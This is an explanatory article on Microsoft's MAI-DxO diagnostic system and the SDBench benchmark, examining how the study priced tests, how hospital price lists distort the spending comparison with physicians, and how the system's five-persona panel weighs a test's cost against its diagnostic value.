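# What Microsoft's MAI-DxO spends on diagnostic tests compared with physicians

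## The study and what it compared

In a simulation built from difficult medical cases, Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO was given a spending limit and named the right disease more than twice as often as physicians who could look things up. The estimated cost of its tests was less than half that of the physicians' tests. Without the limit, the system was slightly more accurate, but its tests cost more than the physicians'.

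MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) is a set of instructions and steps that makes a general-purpose language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, act as a panel of five doctors who discuss a case before each move. It contains no medical model of its own. Microsoft's researchers ran it in several configurations, for example with and without a spending limit, so a figure for its spending means little without the configuration that produced it. The study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, with the system's name shortened to DxO. All the sums in it are estimates, since every case came from an existing file and nobody paid for anything.

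The study tests sequential diagnosis, which is how doctors normally work. They question and examine the patient, order a test, reconsider in light of the result, and stop once the evidence is good enough. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the usual approach in medical AI as all-at-once, meaning the model receives the symptoms, laboratory results and images together and produces a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded the *Science* paper, argues that evaluating models this way can hide serious faults, such as settling on an answer too early or ordering tests indiscriminately. It is also unsuitable for comparing spending, because the model receives every result without having to decide whether a scan is worth its price.

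### One case from start to finish

The simulation is called SDBench, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark. The physician or AI being tested starts with a case summary of two or three sentences and can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file, including the published answer, and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Another language model, the Judge, grades the final diagnosis.

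The preprint includes one complete run of MAI-DxO, on a case that the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published on 26 June 2025. The team did the run the same day. The case summary described a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened soft tissue around her heart and blood vessels and at the back of her abdomen.

Before ordering any tests, MAI-DxO asked the Gatekeeper three rounds of five questions on topics including symptoms, medicines, past operations, work and family history. One answer listed desmopressin, a hormone drug that the woman had started eight days earlier. MAI-DxO asked about this and learned that she had central diabetes insipidus, a disorder of water balance. In the same round, it asked whether she had had any recent scans, and the Gatekeeper returned the findings of two CT scans and an MRI. Because MAI-DxO had not ordered these scans, they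 added nothing to its bill beyond the charge for the visit.

MAI-DxO had ordered no tests until this point. Its panel's leading hypothesis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that thickens tissue, so it ordered the blood test for that along with routine blood work and two markers of inflammation. The markers were high but the IgG4 level was normal, which moved Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition in which certain immune cells build up in bones and organs, to the top of the list. The panel then ordered a needle biopsy of the tissue around the kidney, X-rays of the leg bones, and a test of the biopsy for a particular mutation. All three results fitted Erdheim-Chester disease, and MAI-DxO gave that as its diagnosis. After an automatic prompt to consider whether it was sure and whether any further test would help, it gave the same diagnosis again, which matched the published one.

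The printed transcript also marks which results came from the case file and which the Gatekeeper invented. These marks are hidden from physicians and AI systems. The Gatekeeper invented the normal IgG4 level, the X-ray results and the main biopsy report. Of the results that settled the case, only the mutation came from the file.

Nori and colleagues designed the Gatekeeper to make up realistic results, consistent with the rest of the case, when a test is missing from the file. In early trials it answered "Not Available" instead. They found that this answer showed people they had left the path the original doctors took, and that it discouraged sensible lines of inquiry. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, real and synthetic, and flagged eight as possible problems. After discussing them, the physicians judged that none leaked the diagnosis.

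That is reassuring about leaks, but less informative about whether invented test results are as ambiguous as real ones. A model with access to the diagnosis will tend to write a biopsy report that fits it, whereas real biopsies are sometimes inconclusive. The physicians and the AI all got their results from the same Gatekeeper, so this probably affects the absolute scores more than the gap between physicians and AI. Still, anyone who departs further from the original work-up will get more of these clear-cut invented results.

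In other respects the Gatekeeper is strict. It rejects vague requests such as "blood work" and gives results only for specific tests, such as a "CBC" (a complete blood count). It will not interpret findings or offer hints. Its answers also read more like a medical record than a patient's own account. When MAI-DxO asked the woman to describe her troubles in her own words, the reply included "orthopnea requiring three pillows", a clinical description of trouble breathing while lying flat.

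The Judge compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. A 5 means the same disease or a more specific version of it. A 4 means the core disease is right but a secondary detail is missing or slightly off, which would leave treatment largely unchanged. A 3 means the general category is right but a major error would change what the doctors did next. The study counts scores of 4 and 5 as correct, and its "accuracy" figures are the share of cases with those scores.

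In the preprint, the Judge and the main version of MAI-DxO both ran on OpenAI's o3, so the Judge could have been too lenient with the system's answers. Physicians at Microsoft regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 from human participants, and their grades agreed strongly with the Judge's on both sets. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree, was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the humans'. The physicians disagreed with the Judge on five diagnoses, and in four of these they thought it had been too harsh. The regrading therefore showed little sign that the Judge favored the system.

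### The cases

The main set consists of 304 consecutive cases that NEJM published between 2017 and 2025 in its *Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital*, a long-running teaching series in which doctors work through a difficult case. Some of the diagnoses are ordinary, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, and some are very rare, such as low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a hormonally active tumour. The journal picks cases that are hard and instructive, and none of the patients turns out to be healthy.

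A language model may have read the answers to published cases during training. The team therefore set aside the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, and did not use them until the system's design was final. Most of these were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for its scores.

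The second set is newer and much closer to everyday medicine. It contains 325 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database that covers about 425,000 emergency department stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV-ED*). Nori, Daswani and colleagues write on the benchmark's project page, *SDBench*, that these cases are closer in form to discharge summaries than to the journal's polished articles.

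Physicians did better on the emergency cases than on the NEJM cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that they scored 47% on the emergency set, while MAI-DxO scored 80%. The gap is narrower than on the NEJM cases but still wide, so the system's lead isn't limited to unusual cases.

### The physicians and the other models

For the comparison with physicians, Microsoft recruited 21 practising generalists in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four in hospital medicine. They had a median of 12 years' experience. They typed their questions and orders into a chat window connected to the same Gatekeeper. There was no time limit and no cap on tests, but the team asked them to complete as many cases as they could. They averaged 36 cases each and just under 12 minutes a case.

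The physicians could not use search engines, language models or any other online medical source, because the NEJM cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. But this is an odd way to test doctors, who would normally look things up when a case baffled them.

The *Science* paper keeps the closed-book condition and adds an open-book one, in which physicians could use textbooks and online references. On the NEJM cases, physicians' accuracy was 22% without references and 36% with them, EconoTimes reports, while MAI-DxO's was 83%. If some open-book physicians found a published case, that would have raised their score, and the true accuracy gap would be larger. The open-book group is the fairer comparison, and the figures at the head of this section use it. But the physicians still worked without colleagues, and a real hospital would refer many of these patients to specialists.

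In the preprint, physicians made their requests one at a time, whereas MAI-DxO could bundle up to five questions or three tests into a single turn. When the team limited the system to one request at a time on the 56 held-out cases, its spending fell by about a fifth and its accuracy did not change. A doctor who sees each result before ordering the next test can skip some tests. The team kept the bundling because doctors do order tests in batches, to spare patients repeated needles and waiting.

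The study also compares MAI-DxO with off-the-shelf models, which are the same language models given a short basic instruction and no panel. This comparison shows how much the orchestrator contributes. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the paper, reports that GPT-5 had an accuracy of 78.9% on the NEJM cases alone and 83.2% inside MAI-DxO. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the model, and MAI-DxO changed spending much more than accuracy.

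DoNews describes a case from the paper in which the panel found a diagnosis that GPT-5 alone missed. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease, ordered test after test, and attributed the symptoms to a combination of other causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with hardly any fruit. It suspected scurvy and confirmed it with a blood test for vitamin C.

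### From the preprint to *Science*

Microsoft first released the work in June 2025, before peer review. The release drew attention for its claim that MAI-DxO, running on o3, diagnosed 80% of the NEJM cases correctly, compared with 20% for physicians. The AI systems attempted all 304 cases, while the physicians attempted only the 56 held-out ones. The AI systems tended to score higher on those 56, so this difference did not inflate their advantage.

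The *Science* version was peer reviewed. It adds the emergency cases and the open-book physicians, and it replaces o3 with GPT-5, with a repeat on the later GPT-5.5. Changing the model made little difference to accuracy. On its own, o3 had scored 78.6% on the NEJM cases, almost exactly what GPT-5 scored. Letting the physicians look things up had a much larger effect, cutting the system's advantage from about four times their accuracy to a little over twice.

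The team has also released the code for SDBench, a step that was only a possibility in 2025. Outsiders can now test other models with the same procedure. Nori and colleagues note on the project page that using the NEJM cases requires a licence from the journal, and using the emergency cases requires approved access to the hospital data. The code comes with five invented cases for demonstration.

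## How each test was given a price

In SDBench, physicians and AI systems ordered tests in ordinary words, such as "CT chest with contrast". A program called the cost estimator then gave each order a price in dollars. The study's spending figures all come from these estimates, so they depend on which prices the program used and what it counted as a cost.

### From an order to a dollar figure

US hospitals and insurers identify tests and procedures by standard billing codes called CPT (Current Procedural Terminology) codes. The estimator first uses a language model to read the order and pick the matching code. "CT chest with contrast" corresponds to 71260, and "CBC" (complete blood count) to 85025, which includes a count of each type of white cell. Some investigations need more than one code. A biopsy, for example, usually involves one charge for taking the tissue and another for examining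 it. Nori and colleagues allowed the estimator to attach several codes to one order.

The estimator then looks up each code in a hospital system's published price list and adds the price to the case's total. In the preprint, it found a code for more than 98% of requests, and a language model estimated a price for the rest. Physicians ordered about seven tests per case, so at most about one in seven of their cases would have included an estimated price. Even poor estimates would hardly change an average over hundreds of cases.

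The 98% measures coverage, not how often a hospital's billing department would have chosen the same code. For example, CT scans have separate codes with and without contrast dye, so the model could assign the wrong code to an order that doesn't mention contrast. These errors should affect physicians and AI systems alike, unless one side wrote more precise orders.

On the benchmark's project page, Nori and colleagues list "grounded costing" as a step after the evaluation, so the final bill comes after the case is over. During the case, a version of MAI-DxO with a spending limit uses a separate running estimate from a language model. The two totals can differ, so the final bill can exceed the limit even if the running estimate did not.

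One configuration in the preprint runs several panels independently on the same case, then has another panel choose among their answers. The cost of this configuration includes the tests ordered by every panel, adjusted for duplicates.

### The $300 visit

In the preprint, participants are also charged for questions. An unbroken run of questions, including requests for physical examination findings, counts as one physician visit and costs $300. The visit ends when the participant orders a test, and the next question starts another $300 visit.

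In the Erdheim-Chester case, MAI-DxO asked fifteen questions before its first test, and all of them counted as one $300 visit. Even a single question after a test result costs another $300, so it is cheaper to ask questions before ordering tests. One configuration of MAI-DxO can ask questions but not order tests, so it is charged $300 a case no matter how many questions it asks.

The visit fee is the same whether a doctor or a language model asks the questions, so MAI-DxO's bill includes a charge for physician time that the system did not use. Any saving it shows must therefore come from fewer or cheaper tests, or from fewer visits.

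It is unclear whether the *Science* version keeps this rule. The project page gives the cost of a case as the cost of the tests ordered and doesn't mention visits. That may be shorthand, since parts of the preprint also refer only to test costs, although its totals include visits. Dropping the visit fee would have little effect on a bill of several thousand dollars, but would greatly reduce the bill for a case that the system solved mostly by asking questions.

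### Two price lists

The preprint took its prices from a table that an unnamed large US health system published in 2023. The *Science* version reportedly used the chargemaster, a hospital's list of standard prices before any discount, of Kaiser Permanente Washington, consulted in April 2026. Kaiser Permanente is a health insurer that also runs hospitals and clinics.

Federal rules require most US hospitals to publish several prices for every item, according to *First Look at New Hospital Price Transparency Provisions* by Claxton, Cotter and colleagues. These are the gross charge (the chargemaster price), a discounted price for patients who pay cash, and the rate agreed with each insurer. A price from a hospital's published table could be any of these quite different numbers, and the preprint refers only to a "pricing table".

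Dollar figures from the preprint and from *Science* cannot be compared directly. Hospitals charge very different amounts for the same code, even within one state. *Complete blood cell count (red cells, white blood cell, platelets), automated test*, on the consumer site MedicalPriceCheck, gives a list price of $80 at one hospital in Washington state. *Complete Blood Count (CBC) Cost at Valley Medical Center* gives $16 for the same code at a hospital in Renton, near Seattle. The price lists behind the preprint and *Science* figures are also about three years apart. The underlying model changed as well, so a different total in *Science* could reflect different ordering, different prices, or both.

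Kaiser's Washington list may also be a poor match for these cases. In *Price transparency in Washington*, Kaiser Permanente names one hospital in the state, Central Medical Center, and describes it as small, with limited inpatient operations. The NEJM cases come from a large teaching hospital, and some require tests that a small hospital may never perform. If the list has no price for these tests, the estimator would have had to use a model's guess more often than it did in the preprint.

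Published price files also contain mistakes. *What Hospitals Charge in Washington*, an analysis of 44 common procedures at ten hospitals, found an MRI listed at $1.70 and a hip replacement at $4.22. Kaiser's file may have no such errors, but a wrong price for a valid code would be added to the bill unchanged, because the method described in the preprint has a model estimate a price only when no code matches.

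### A sample bill

Suppose a doctor asks a patient a round of questions and orders a blood count. After seeing the result, the doctor asks a second round of questions, then orders a chest CT with contrast and a biopsy of tissue just under the skin near the hip. Under the preprint's rules, with real published prices, the bill would look like this:

| Item | Price | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| First round of questions | $300 | SDBench's fixed fee |
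| Complete blood count (85025) | $80 | List price |
| Second round of questions | $300 | SDBench's fixed fee |
| Chest CT with contrast (71260) | $422 | Negotiated rate |
| Soft-tissue biopsy (27040) | $493 | List price |
| **Total** | **$1,595** | |

The blood count is the $80 one from above. The biopsy price comes from Columbia Basin Hospital's *Chargemaster for CMS Pricing Transparency* (2022). It covers taking the tissue but not the laboratory's examination of it, which would add another code. The CT price comes from *Kaiser National Transplant*, an online compilation of what appear to be negotiated hospital rates. It lists $422 for this scan, along with figures of $244 and $765. A chargemaster price would probably be higher than the $422 in the table.

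The two visits make up 38% of the total. If the doctor had asked everything before ordering the blood count, the bill would have been $1,295. Using Valley Medical Center's $16 price for the blood count lowers the total by only 4%. The CT price has a larger effect, with the total ranging from $1,417 at the lowest of the three CT prices to $1,938 at the highest.

### List prices and the prices people pay

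Few people pay the chargemaster price. Kaiser Permanente says that its listed charges are the same for all patients but that most would not be expected to pay them. Insurers negotiate lower rates, and hospitals often give a discount for cash. At the hospital that lists a blood count at $80, the cash price is $68 and the insurer Cigna's negotiated rate is $64, a fifth below the list price. Valley Medical Center cuts its $16 list price by nearly a third, to $11, for patients who pay cash.

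Discounts can be much larger for Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Kaiser Permanente's 2025 reduction from gross hospital charges in Washington is 49%, according to its *Amounts Generally Billed*. Kaiser calculated this from what Medicare and its patients paid for emergency and medically necessary care between October 2023 and September 2024. At that average rate, the $80 blood count would come to about $41 and the $493 biopsy to about $251. These are rough illustrations, because they apply one company's average to other hospitals' prices, and the discount on a particular test may be far from the average.

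Even negotiated rates for the same scan vary widely. The compilation that supplied the CT price also lists a brain MRI without contrast at $557, with a lower figure of $323 and a higher one of $1,010. For both scans, the higher figure is about three times the lower.

A chargemaster therefore overstates what most payers spend, and the totals in *Science*, if they rest on Kaiser's, are probably too high as estimates of real payments. It is still practical for a benchmark because it gives each item a single price in dollars. Negotiated rates are harder to use. Claxton and colleagues examined the rates for two common types of hospital admission and found that hospitals used the same data field for final rates and for base rates that a formula would later adjust. Telling them apart required reading free-text notes.

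Under revisions that took effect in January 2026, a hospital whose rate depends on a percentage or formula must also publish the median and percentiles of the amounts it received. These figures may make it easier for researchers to build a price list closer to what insurers pay.

### When the choice of prices changes the comparison

In the preprint, a case's total cost is $300 per visit plus the price of each test. Doubling or halving all of these prices, including the visit fee, would double or halve every participant's total, so the percentage gap between any two participants would stay the same.

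In one case in the preprint, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Without the orchestrator, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered tests including a brain MRI and an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A blood panel for toxic alcohols supported the diagnosis, and the bill came to $795, which is 77% less. Halving every price would reduce the bills to about $1,716 and $398 but leave the difference at 77%.

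But the $300 visit fee does not come from the price list, and it makes up a larger share of each bill if only the test prices fall. Suppose that both bills in this case included one visit. Halving the test prices would reduce the bills to about $1,866 and $548, and the gap would shrink to 71%. Replacing list prices with Medicare rates could therefore narrow a percentage gap somewhat, even if those rates were lower by the same percentage for every test.

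Changing the price of scans relative to blood tests can change which doctor spends less, even if neither changes what they order. Suppose two doctors each ask one round of questions, at $300. One then orders a chest CT at $422, and the other orders six blood tests at $80 each. Their bills are $722 and $780, so the doctor who ordered the scan spent 7% less. If the CT costs $765 instead, that doctor's bill rises to $1,065, which is 37% more than the other's. If the CT stays at $422 but the blood tests cost $16 each, the second doctor's bill falls to $396, little more than half of the first's.

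Real price lists differ in both ways. In the compilation of negotiated rates, the chest CT costs about 76% as much as the brain MRI at all three price levels. But a simple emergency department visit costs slightly less than the MRI at the lowest level ($317 against $323) and 36% more at the middle one ($756 against $557).

The price list matters most when participants order different kinds of tests. If MAI-DxO orders fewer tests of every kind than physicians do, almost any list will give a similar percentage saving, but if it replaces scans with blood tests, a list with expensive scans will make the saving look larger. A moderate change in relative prices could reverse a 10% difference in spending, but only an extreme change could reverse a difference of more than half.

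The best check would be to price the same orders using several price lists and see how much the spending gap changes. Outsiders may soon be able to do this. 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that Microsoft is releasing the cost-estimation algorithm to researchers.

### What the bill leaves out

Nori and colleagues included cost partly to discourage unrealistic behaviour, such as ordering every available scan. They also treated price as a rough stand-in for other burdens, including invasiveness, waiting time and the limits that insurers impose. The prices above suggest that it is a very rough one, so a system that minimises dollars will not necessarily minimise harm or discomfort. In the sample bill, cutting out a piece of tissue costs only $71 more than a CT scan. A brain MRI, which uses no X-rays, costs more than a chest CT, which exposes the patient to radiation.

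Some of the missing items are ordinary expenses. The preprint mentions the time physicians spend reporting results, equipment maintenance and patients' travel. Hospital price lists can also leave out doctors' fees. Sharp, a hospital group in San Diego, tells patients that its listed charges cover only hospital services, and that radiologists and pathologists bill separately. A radiologist normally has to read a scan and a pathologist has to examine a biopsy, while a machine produces a routine blood count. A price list that excludes these fees therefore makes scans and biopsies look too cheap compared with blood tests.

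SDBench also leaves out the cost of waiting for results. In SDBench a biopsy result arrives as soon as the participant asks for it. In a hospital it can take days, and a patient who is too ill to go home occupies a bed throughout. Ordering tests one at a time might mean fewer tests but a longer hospital stay, and SDBench would count the savings on tests but not the cost of the extra days.

The bill also leaves out most of the cost of false alarms. Real scans sometimes reveal a harmless spot that leads to further scans or even surgery. SDBench charges for follow-up tests that a participant orders during the case, but for nothing afterwards. Because the Gatekeeper's invented results fit the rest of the case, unnecessary tests probably produce fewer misleading findings than they would in real patients. The NEJM cases included no healthy patients, so they could not be used to measure how often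 MAI-DxO would find disease in someone who had none. Including the cost of false alarms would add the most to the bill of whoever orders the most tests.

SDBench also leaves out the cost of treatment, which probably favours the physicians. It stops counting costs when the participant commits to a diagnosis, whether or not it is right. Physicians with access to references were wrong on nearly two thirds of the NEJM cases. Many of those patients would in reality have had more tests, or treatment for a disease they did not have.

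Nori and colleagues acknowledge that US prices vary by region, hospital and insurer, and call their estimates "first-order approximations". They argue that the estimates can still show how accuracy trades off against spending because they applied the same method to every participant. Using the same method helps against one kind of bias, since a CT costs the same whoever orders it, but it works less well for the omitted costs, because participants differ in which tests they order and how often they are wrong.

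The bills also leave out the cost of running the language model. In the preprint, Nori and colleagues put this at about $0.15 a case, one two-thousandth of the fee for a single visit, and treated it as negligible. GPT-5 may cost more or less to run than o3, but even a hundredfold increase would bring the cost to only $15 a case, less than Valley Medical Center's list price for a blood count. A hospital would spend more than this, because it would also have to connect the system to its records and pay doctors to check its orders.

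## How MAI-DxO weighs a test's cost against what it would reveal

Whether a test is worth ordering depends on its price and on whether the result could change what the doctor does. A $1,500 scan can be worth the money if it prevents a serious mistake, but not if the doctor would do the same thing whatever it showed. The standard way to work this out in decision theory is to calculate the value of information. In the version of MAI-DxO that Microsoft has described in detail, a language model plays five doctors who debate which tests to order, without doing this calculation. In one configuration, the model also sees estimated prices.

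### What a test result is worth

The value of a test's information is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after the result. "Loss" means the harm a wrong decision would do, measured in dollars so that a doctor can compare it with the test's price. "Expected" means averaged over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. The doctor should order the test if the information is worth more than the price.

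Suppose a patient has either disease A (60% probability) or disease B (40%). A wrong diagnosis costs $10,000. A doctor who has to decide immediately will choose A and be wrong 40% of the time, for an expected loss of $4,000.

A $1,500 test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever disease the patient has. A doctor who follows it will be wrong 10% of the time, with an expected loss of $1,000. The test is therefore worth $3,000, twice its price, and the doctor should order it. The expected total cost is $2,500, the price of the test plus the remaining expected loss.

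Now suppose the doctor can first ask a free question whose answer points to the right disease 75% of the time. A misleading answer doesn't make a misleading test result any more or less likely. Of 100 patients, 60 have A, and the answer points to A for 45 of them and to B for 15. The other 40 have B, and the answer points to B for 30 of them and to A for 10.

If the answer points to B, 30 of the 45 patients in that group have B. Diagnosing B without the test would be wrong a third of the time, for an expected loss of $3,333. The test would cut that loss to $1,000, so it is worth about $2,333 and the doctor should still order it.

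If the answer points to A, 45 of the 55 patients have A. Diagnosing A straight away would be wrong 18% of the time, for an expected loss of $1,818. The test is now worth only about $818, less than its price, so the doctor should skip it. The answer points to A in 55% of cases, so the expected total cost is 55% of $1,818 plus 45% of $2,500, or $2,125.

| Approach | Average spent on tests | Correct diagnoses | Expected total cost |
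|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose immediately | $0 | 60% | $4,000 |
| Ask the question, never test | $0 | 75% | $2,500 |
| Ask, then test only if the answer points to B | $675 | 85.5% | $2,125 |
| Always test | $1,500 | 90% | $2,500 |

The question doesn't help a doctor who always orders the test, because the test result is the better guide whenever it conflicts with the answer. The question's whole benefit, $375 per patient, comes from letting the doctor skip the test when it isn't worth the money. If the question cost $300, the price of a visit in SDBench, the benefit would shrink to $75.

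The approach with the lowest total cost is less accurate than testing everyone. Testing everyone would add 4.5 correct diagnoses per 100 patients, but each would cost about $18,300, which is more than the $10,000 assigned to a wrong diagnosis. Someone has to set that second figure before the calculation can be used, and the best choice depends on it. At $20,000, the best choice would be to test everyone, and at $5,000, it would be to ask the question and never test.

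SDBench sets no such price. It reports accuracy and spending separately, so readers must decide how much accuracy is worth paying for. The last three approaches in the table would all lie on the accuracy-cost frontier, the study's term for the set of results that no other result beats on both accuracy and cost. Diagnosing immediately would not lie on it, because asking the question costs nothing and is more accurate.

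In the example, both mistakes are equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. If missing B cost $30,000 and missing A cost $10,000, a doctor who had to decide immediately should treat the patient for B, even though A is more likely. SDBench's accuracy score also weights all mistakes equally, so a missed cancer and a missed minor infection each count as one wrong answer.

A test has no value, whatever its price, if none of its possible results would change the decision. Suppose the doctor is already 95% sure that the diagnosis is A rather than B. Of 1,000 such patients, the test would point to B for 95 who have A and 45 who have B. A would still be more likely after a result pointing to B, so the test would not change the decision.

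Two such tests can be worth something together even though each is worth nothing alone. If a second, independent test of the same quality also pointed to B, B would be about four times as likely as A. With the same $10,000 loss, the pair is worth $310. A program that values tests one at a time would miss this. But checking every sequence quickly becomes impractical, because 20 available tests can form nearly 1.9 million sequences of five.

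### The programs that did the sums

Computers worked on problems like this long before language models. Nori and colleagues cite a model of sequential diagnosis that Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett published in 1968, and Pathfinder, a 1980s system for pathologists. Eric Horvitz, who helped build Pathfinder, also co-wrote the MAI-DxO study. These programs combined probabilities with decision theory, and Nori and colleagues credit the approach with expert-level performance in kidney disease, pathology and trauma care.

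The programs were hard to build, so they did not spread widely. Each one required detailed data on how often each finding occurs in each disease, and experts had to curate it. The two-disease example above needs only a handful of numbers, but a program covering 100 diseases and 200 findings would need 20,000 probabilities, even if the findings were independent of one another within each disease. Many are not. Fever and a fast pulse, for example, tend to occur together.

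A language model trained on a huge amount of medical text can assess almost any finding in almost any disease without anyone filling in a table of probabilities. But nobody has checked the probabilities behind its assessments, and they may never appear in its output.

### One round of the panel

MAI-DxO splits the work among five roles, all played by the same language model. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, ranked by probability, and revises it after each new finding. Dr. Test-Chooser chooses up to three tests that would best tell the leading diagnoses apart.

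Dr. Challenger looks for evidence that doesn't fit the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it. Dr. Stewardship recommends cheaper tests that would show the same thing, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to show much. Dr. Checklist silently checks that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent. Checking the names is useful in SDBench because the Gatekeeper turns down vague requests.

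MAI-DxO considers most of what is needed to calculate the value of information. Dr. Hypothesis handles the probabilities, Dr. Test-Chooser considers how much a result would shift them, and Dr. Stewardship considers the price. But none of the five personas is assigned to estimate how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do, the number that determined the best approach in the example.

The roles discuss the case in what Nori and colleagues call a "Chain of Debate", then agree on one action. The panel can ask up to five questions, order up to three tests, or give a diagnosis. It should diagnose only when its certainty exceeds a threshold, but the preprint gives no figure for that threshold.

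A single confidence threshold is a crude rule for when to stop testing, because the right time to stop depends on what the next test costs and what it could show. In the example, the $1,500 test is worth ordering until the doctor is 75% sure of the diagnosis. If it cost $500, it would be worth ordering until the doctor was 85% sure. A panel with a fixed threshold will therefore sometimes order tests that aren't worth their price and sometimes skip cheap ones that are.

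The five roles also offer less variety than a real panel would, because they all draw on the same model's knowledge. They can lead the model to reconsider its first idea, but if it has never linked a symptom to a disease, assigning it another role is unlikely to help.

Even so, the instructions improved results with many models. Nori and colleagues developed them mainly on GPT-4.1, then tested them on models from six families, including Gemini, Claude and Llama. Accuracy rose by an average of 11 percentage points, with the largest gains among the weaker models. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the gains in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but the fall in costs was statistically significant. The preprint does not report any runs with a single role removed, so it is unclear how much of that saving came from Dr. Stewardship.

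These names and duties come from the 2025 preprint. Accounts of the *Science* version describe a similar panel in less detail. Monitor's *Microsoftova umetna inteligenca uspešnejša od zdravnikov* (2026), a Slovenian news report, describes one virtual specialist that proposes diagnoses, one that challenges assumptions and suggests further tests, and one that monitors spending. It says a central coordinating system makes the final decision about the next step, whereas in the preprint the panel decides by consensus. The design may have changed, or the news report may describe the same design more loosely.

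### A blood test before a biopsy

The printed transcript of the Erdheim-Chester case includes short summaries of the debate before each of the two test orders. Before the first order, the panel ranked IgG4-related disease ahead of Erdheim-Chester disease and lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. It chose the IgG4 blood test, which it considered decisive, because a very high level would strongly support the leading diagnosis and the test was inexpensive.

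Dr. Challenger pointed out that signs of disease in the bones would favour Erdheim-Chester, but accepted that the blood test was quicker and cheaper. Dr. Test-Chooser added routine blood work as a precaution and two markers of inflammation, noting that a single blood draw would cover everything. Dr. Stewardship approved the order after finding no duplicates, no more than three tests and nothing expensive.

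The three-test limit was loose. The panel listed a blood count and a metabolic panel as one test and the two inflammation markers as another, so it ordered five separate blood tests or panels. Only the IgG4 test was specifically meant to distinguish between the three diagnoses. The limit therefore controls the number of lines in an order better than it controls spending, although the cost estimator can still charge for each part of a combined order.

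The IgG4 level was normal, and Dr. Stewardship then approved a biopsy as essential under a "tissue-proof rule". The transcript includes no explanation of this rule, but the name suggests a standing instruction to confirm certain diagnoses with a tissue sample. If so, the panel approved its most invasive test by applying a rule, without comparing the test's value with its price.

Doing a cheap test first saves money on average if it is likely enough to make the expensive one unnecessary. Suppose the blood test costs $80 and the biopsy $493, the prices of the blood count and the soft-tissue biopsy in the sample bill above. Doing the blood test first saves money on average if it has more than a 16% chance of making the biopsy unnecessary. A needle biopsy deep in the abdomen, guided by a CT scan, would probably cost more, so an even smaller chance would be enough.

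But if the panel required tissue whatever the blood test showed, that chance was close to zero. The blood test could still help by showing what else to look for, such as the bone changes and the mutation that the panel checked next. But the panel also asked the laboratory to stain the biopsy for IgG4, which would have checked for IgG4-related disease anyway. The blood test was a sensible precaution, but it's hard to show that it saved anything.

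The leg X-rays depart even more clearly from the theory. Dr. Test-Chooser said they were cheap and the bone pattern was highly suggestive, which was a good reason to order them before the biopsy. The panel ordered both at the same time, so it paid for the X-rays without knowing whether the biopsy alone would be enough for a diagnosis. Ordering the question and the test together in the two-disease example would be the same kind of mistake, and would raise the expected total cost from $2,125 to $2,500. This helps explain why limiting MAI-DxO to one request at a time cut its spending by about a fifth without reducing its accuracy.

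At the end of a case, an automatic prompt asks MAI-DxO whether it is sure of its diagnosis and again brings up cost. The prompt instructs it to prefer questions and cheaper or less invasive tests, and to avoid repeating earlier tests. It gives no dollar figure, but it allows an expensive test if the panel thinks one is necessary to confirm the diagnosis or rule it out.

### The budget tracker

Without prices, Dr. Stewardship has only the language model's general knowledge of test costs, which is enough to tell that a blood count is cheaper than an MRI but not whether a particular hospital charges $16 or $80 for the blood count. Before an order goes through, the budget tracker uses a separate call to a language model to estimate what the case has cost so far and what each new test would add. The panel can then cancel any of the tests.

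Suppose the panel has a $1,000 limit and has spent $300 on one round of questions and $80 on a blood count. It now proposes a $422 chest CT and a $493 biopsy. If the tracker's estimates match these prices, it will show $380 spent so far and $1,295 with both tests. The panel could drop the biopsy and finish at $802, or drop the CT and finish at $873. The tests cost almost the same, so the panel should keep whichever is more likely to change the diagnosis. It has to judge that itself, because the tracker doesn't estimate it.

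The preprint describes the panel as able to cancel tests but mentions no mechanism that blocks an order over the limit, so the limit may work as strong advice. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft's announcement of the preprint, King and Nori (2025) describe a similar sequence, in which the system chooses an action, checks the cost and verifies its own reasoning before deciding whether to proceed. They argue that without cost constraints an AI system might order every possible test, whatever the expense, discomfort or delay.

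A spending limit is a different rule from value of information, which weighs each test's cost against the worth of what it would reveal. A doctor using value of information would order a $1,500 test worth $3,000 even after spending a great deal, and would refuse a $100 test worth $50 even with most of the budget left. A spending limit can block the first test and does nothing to discourage the second. Because the limit is the same for every case, it barely affects easy cases and has its strongest effect on hard ones, where further testing may be worth the most.

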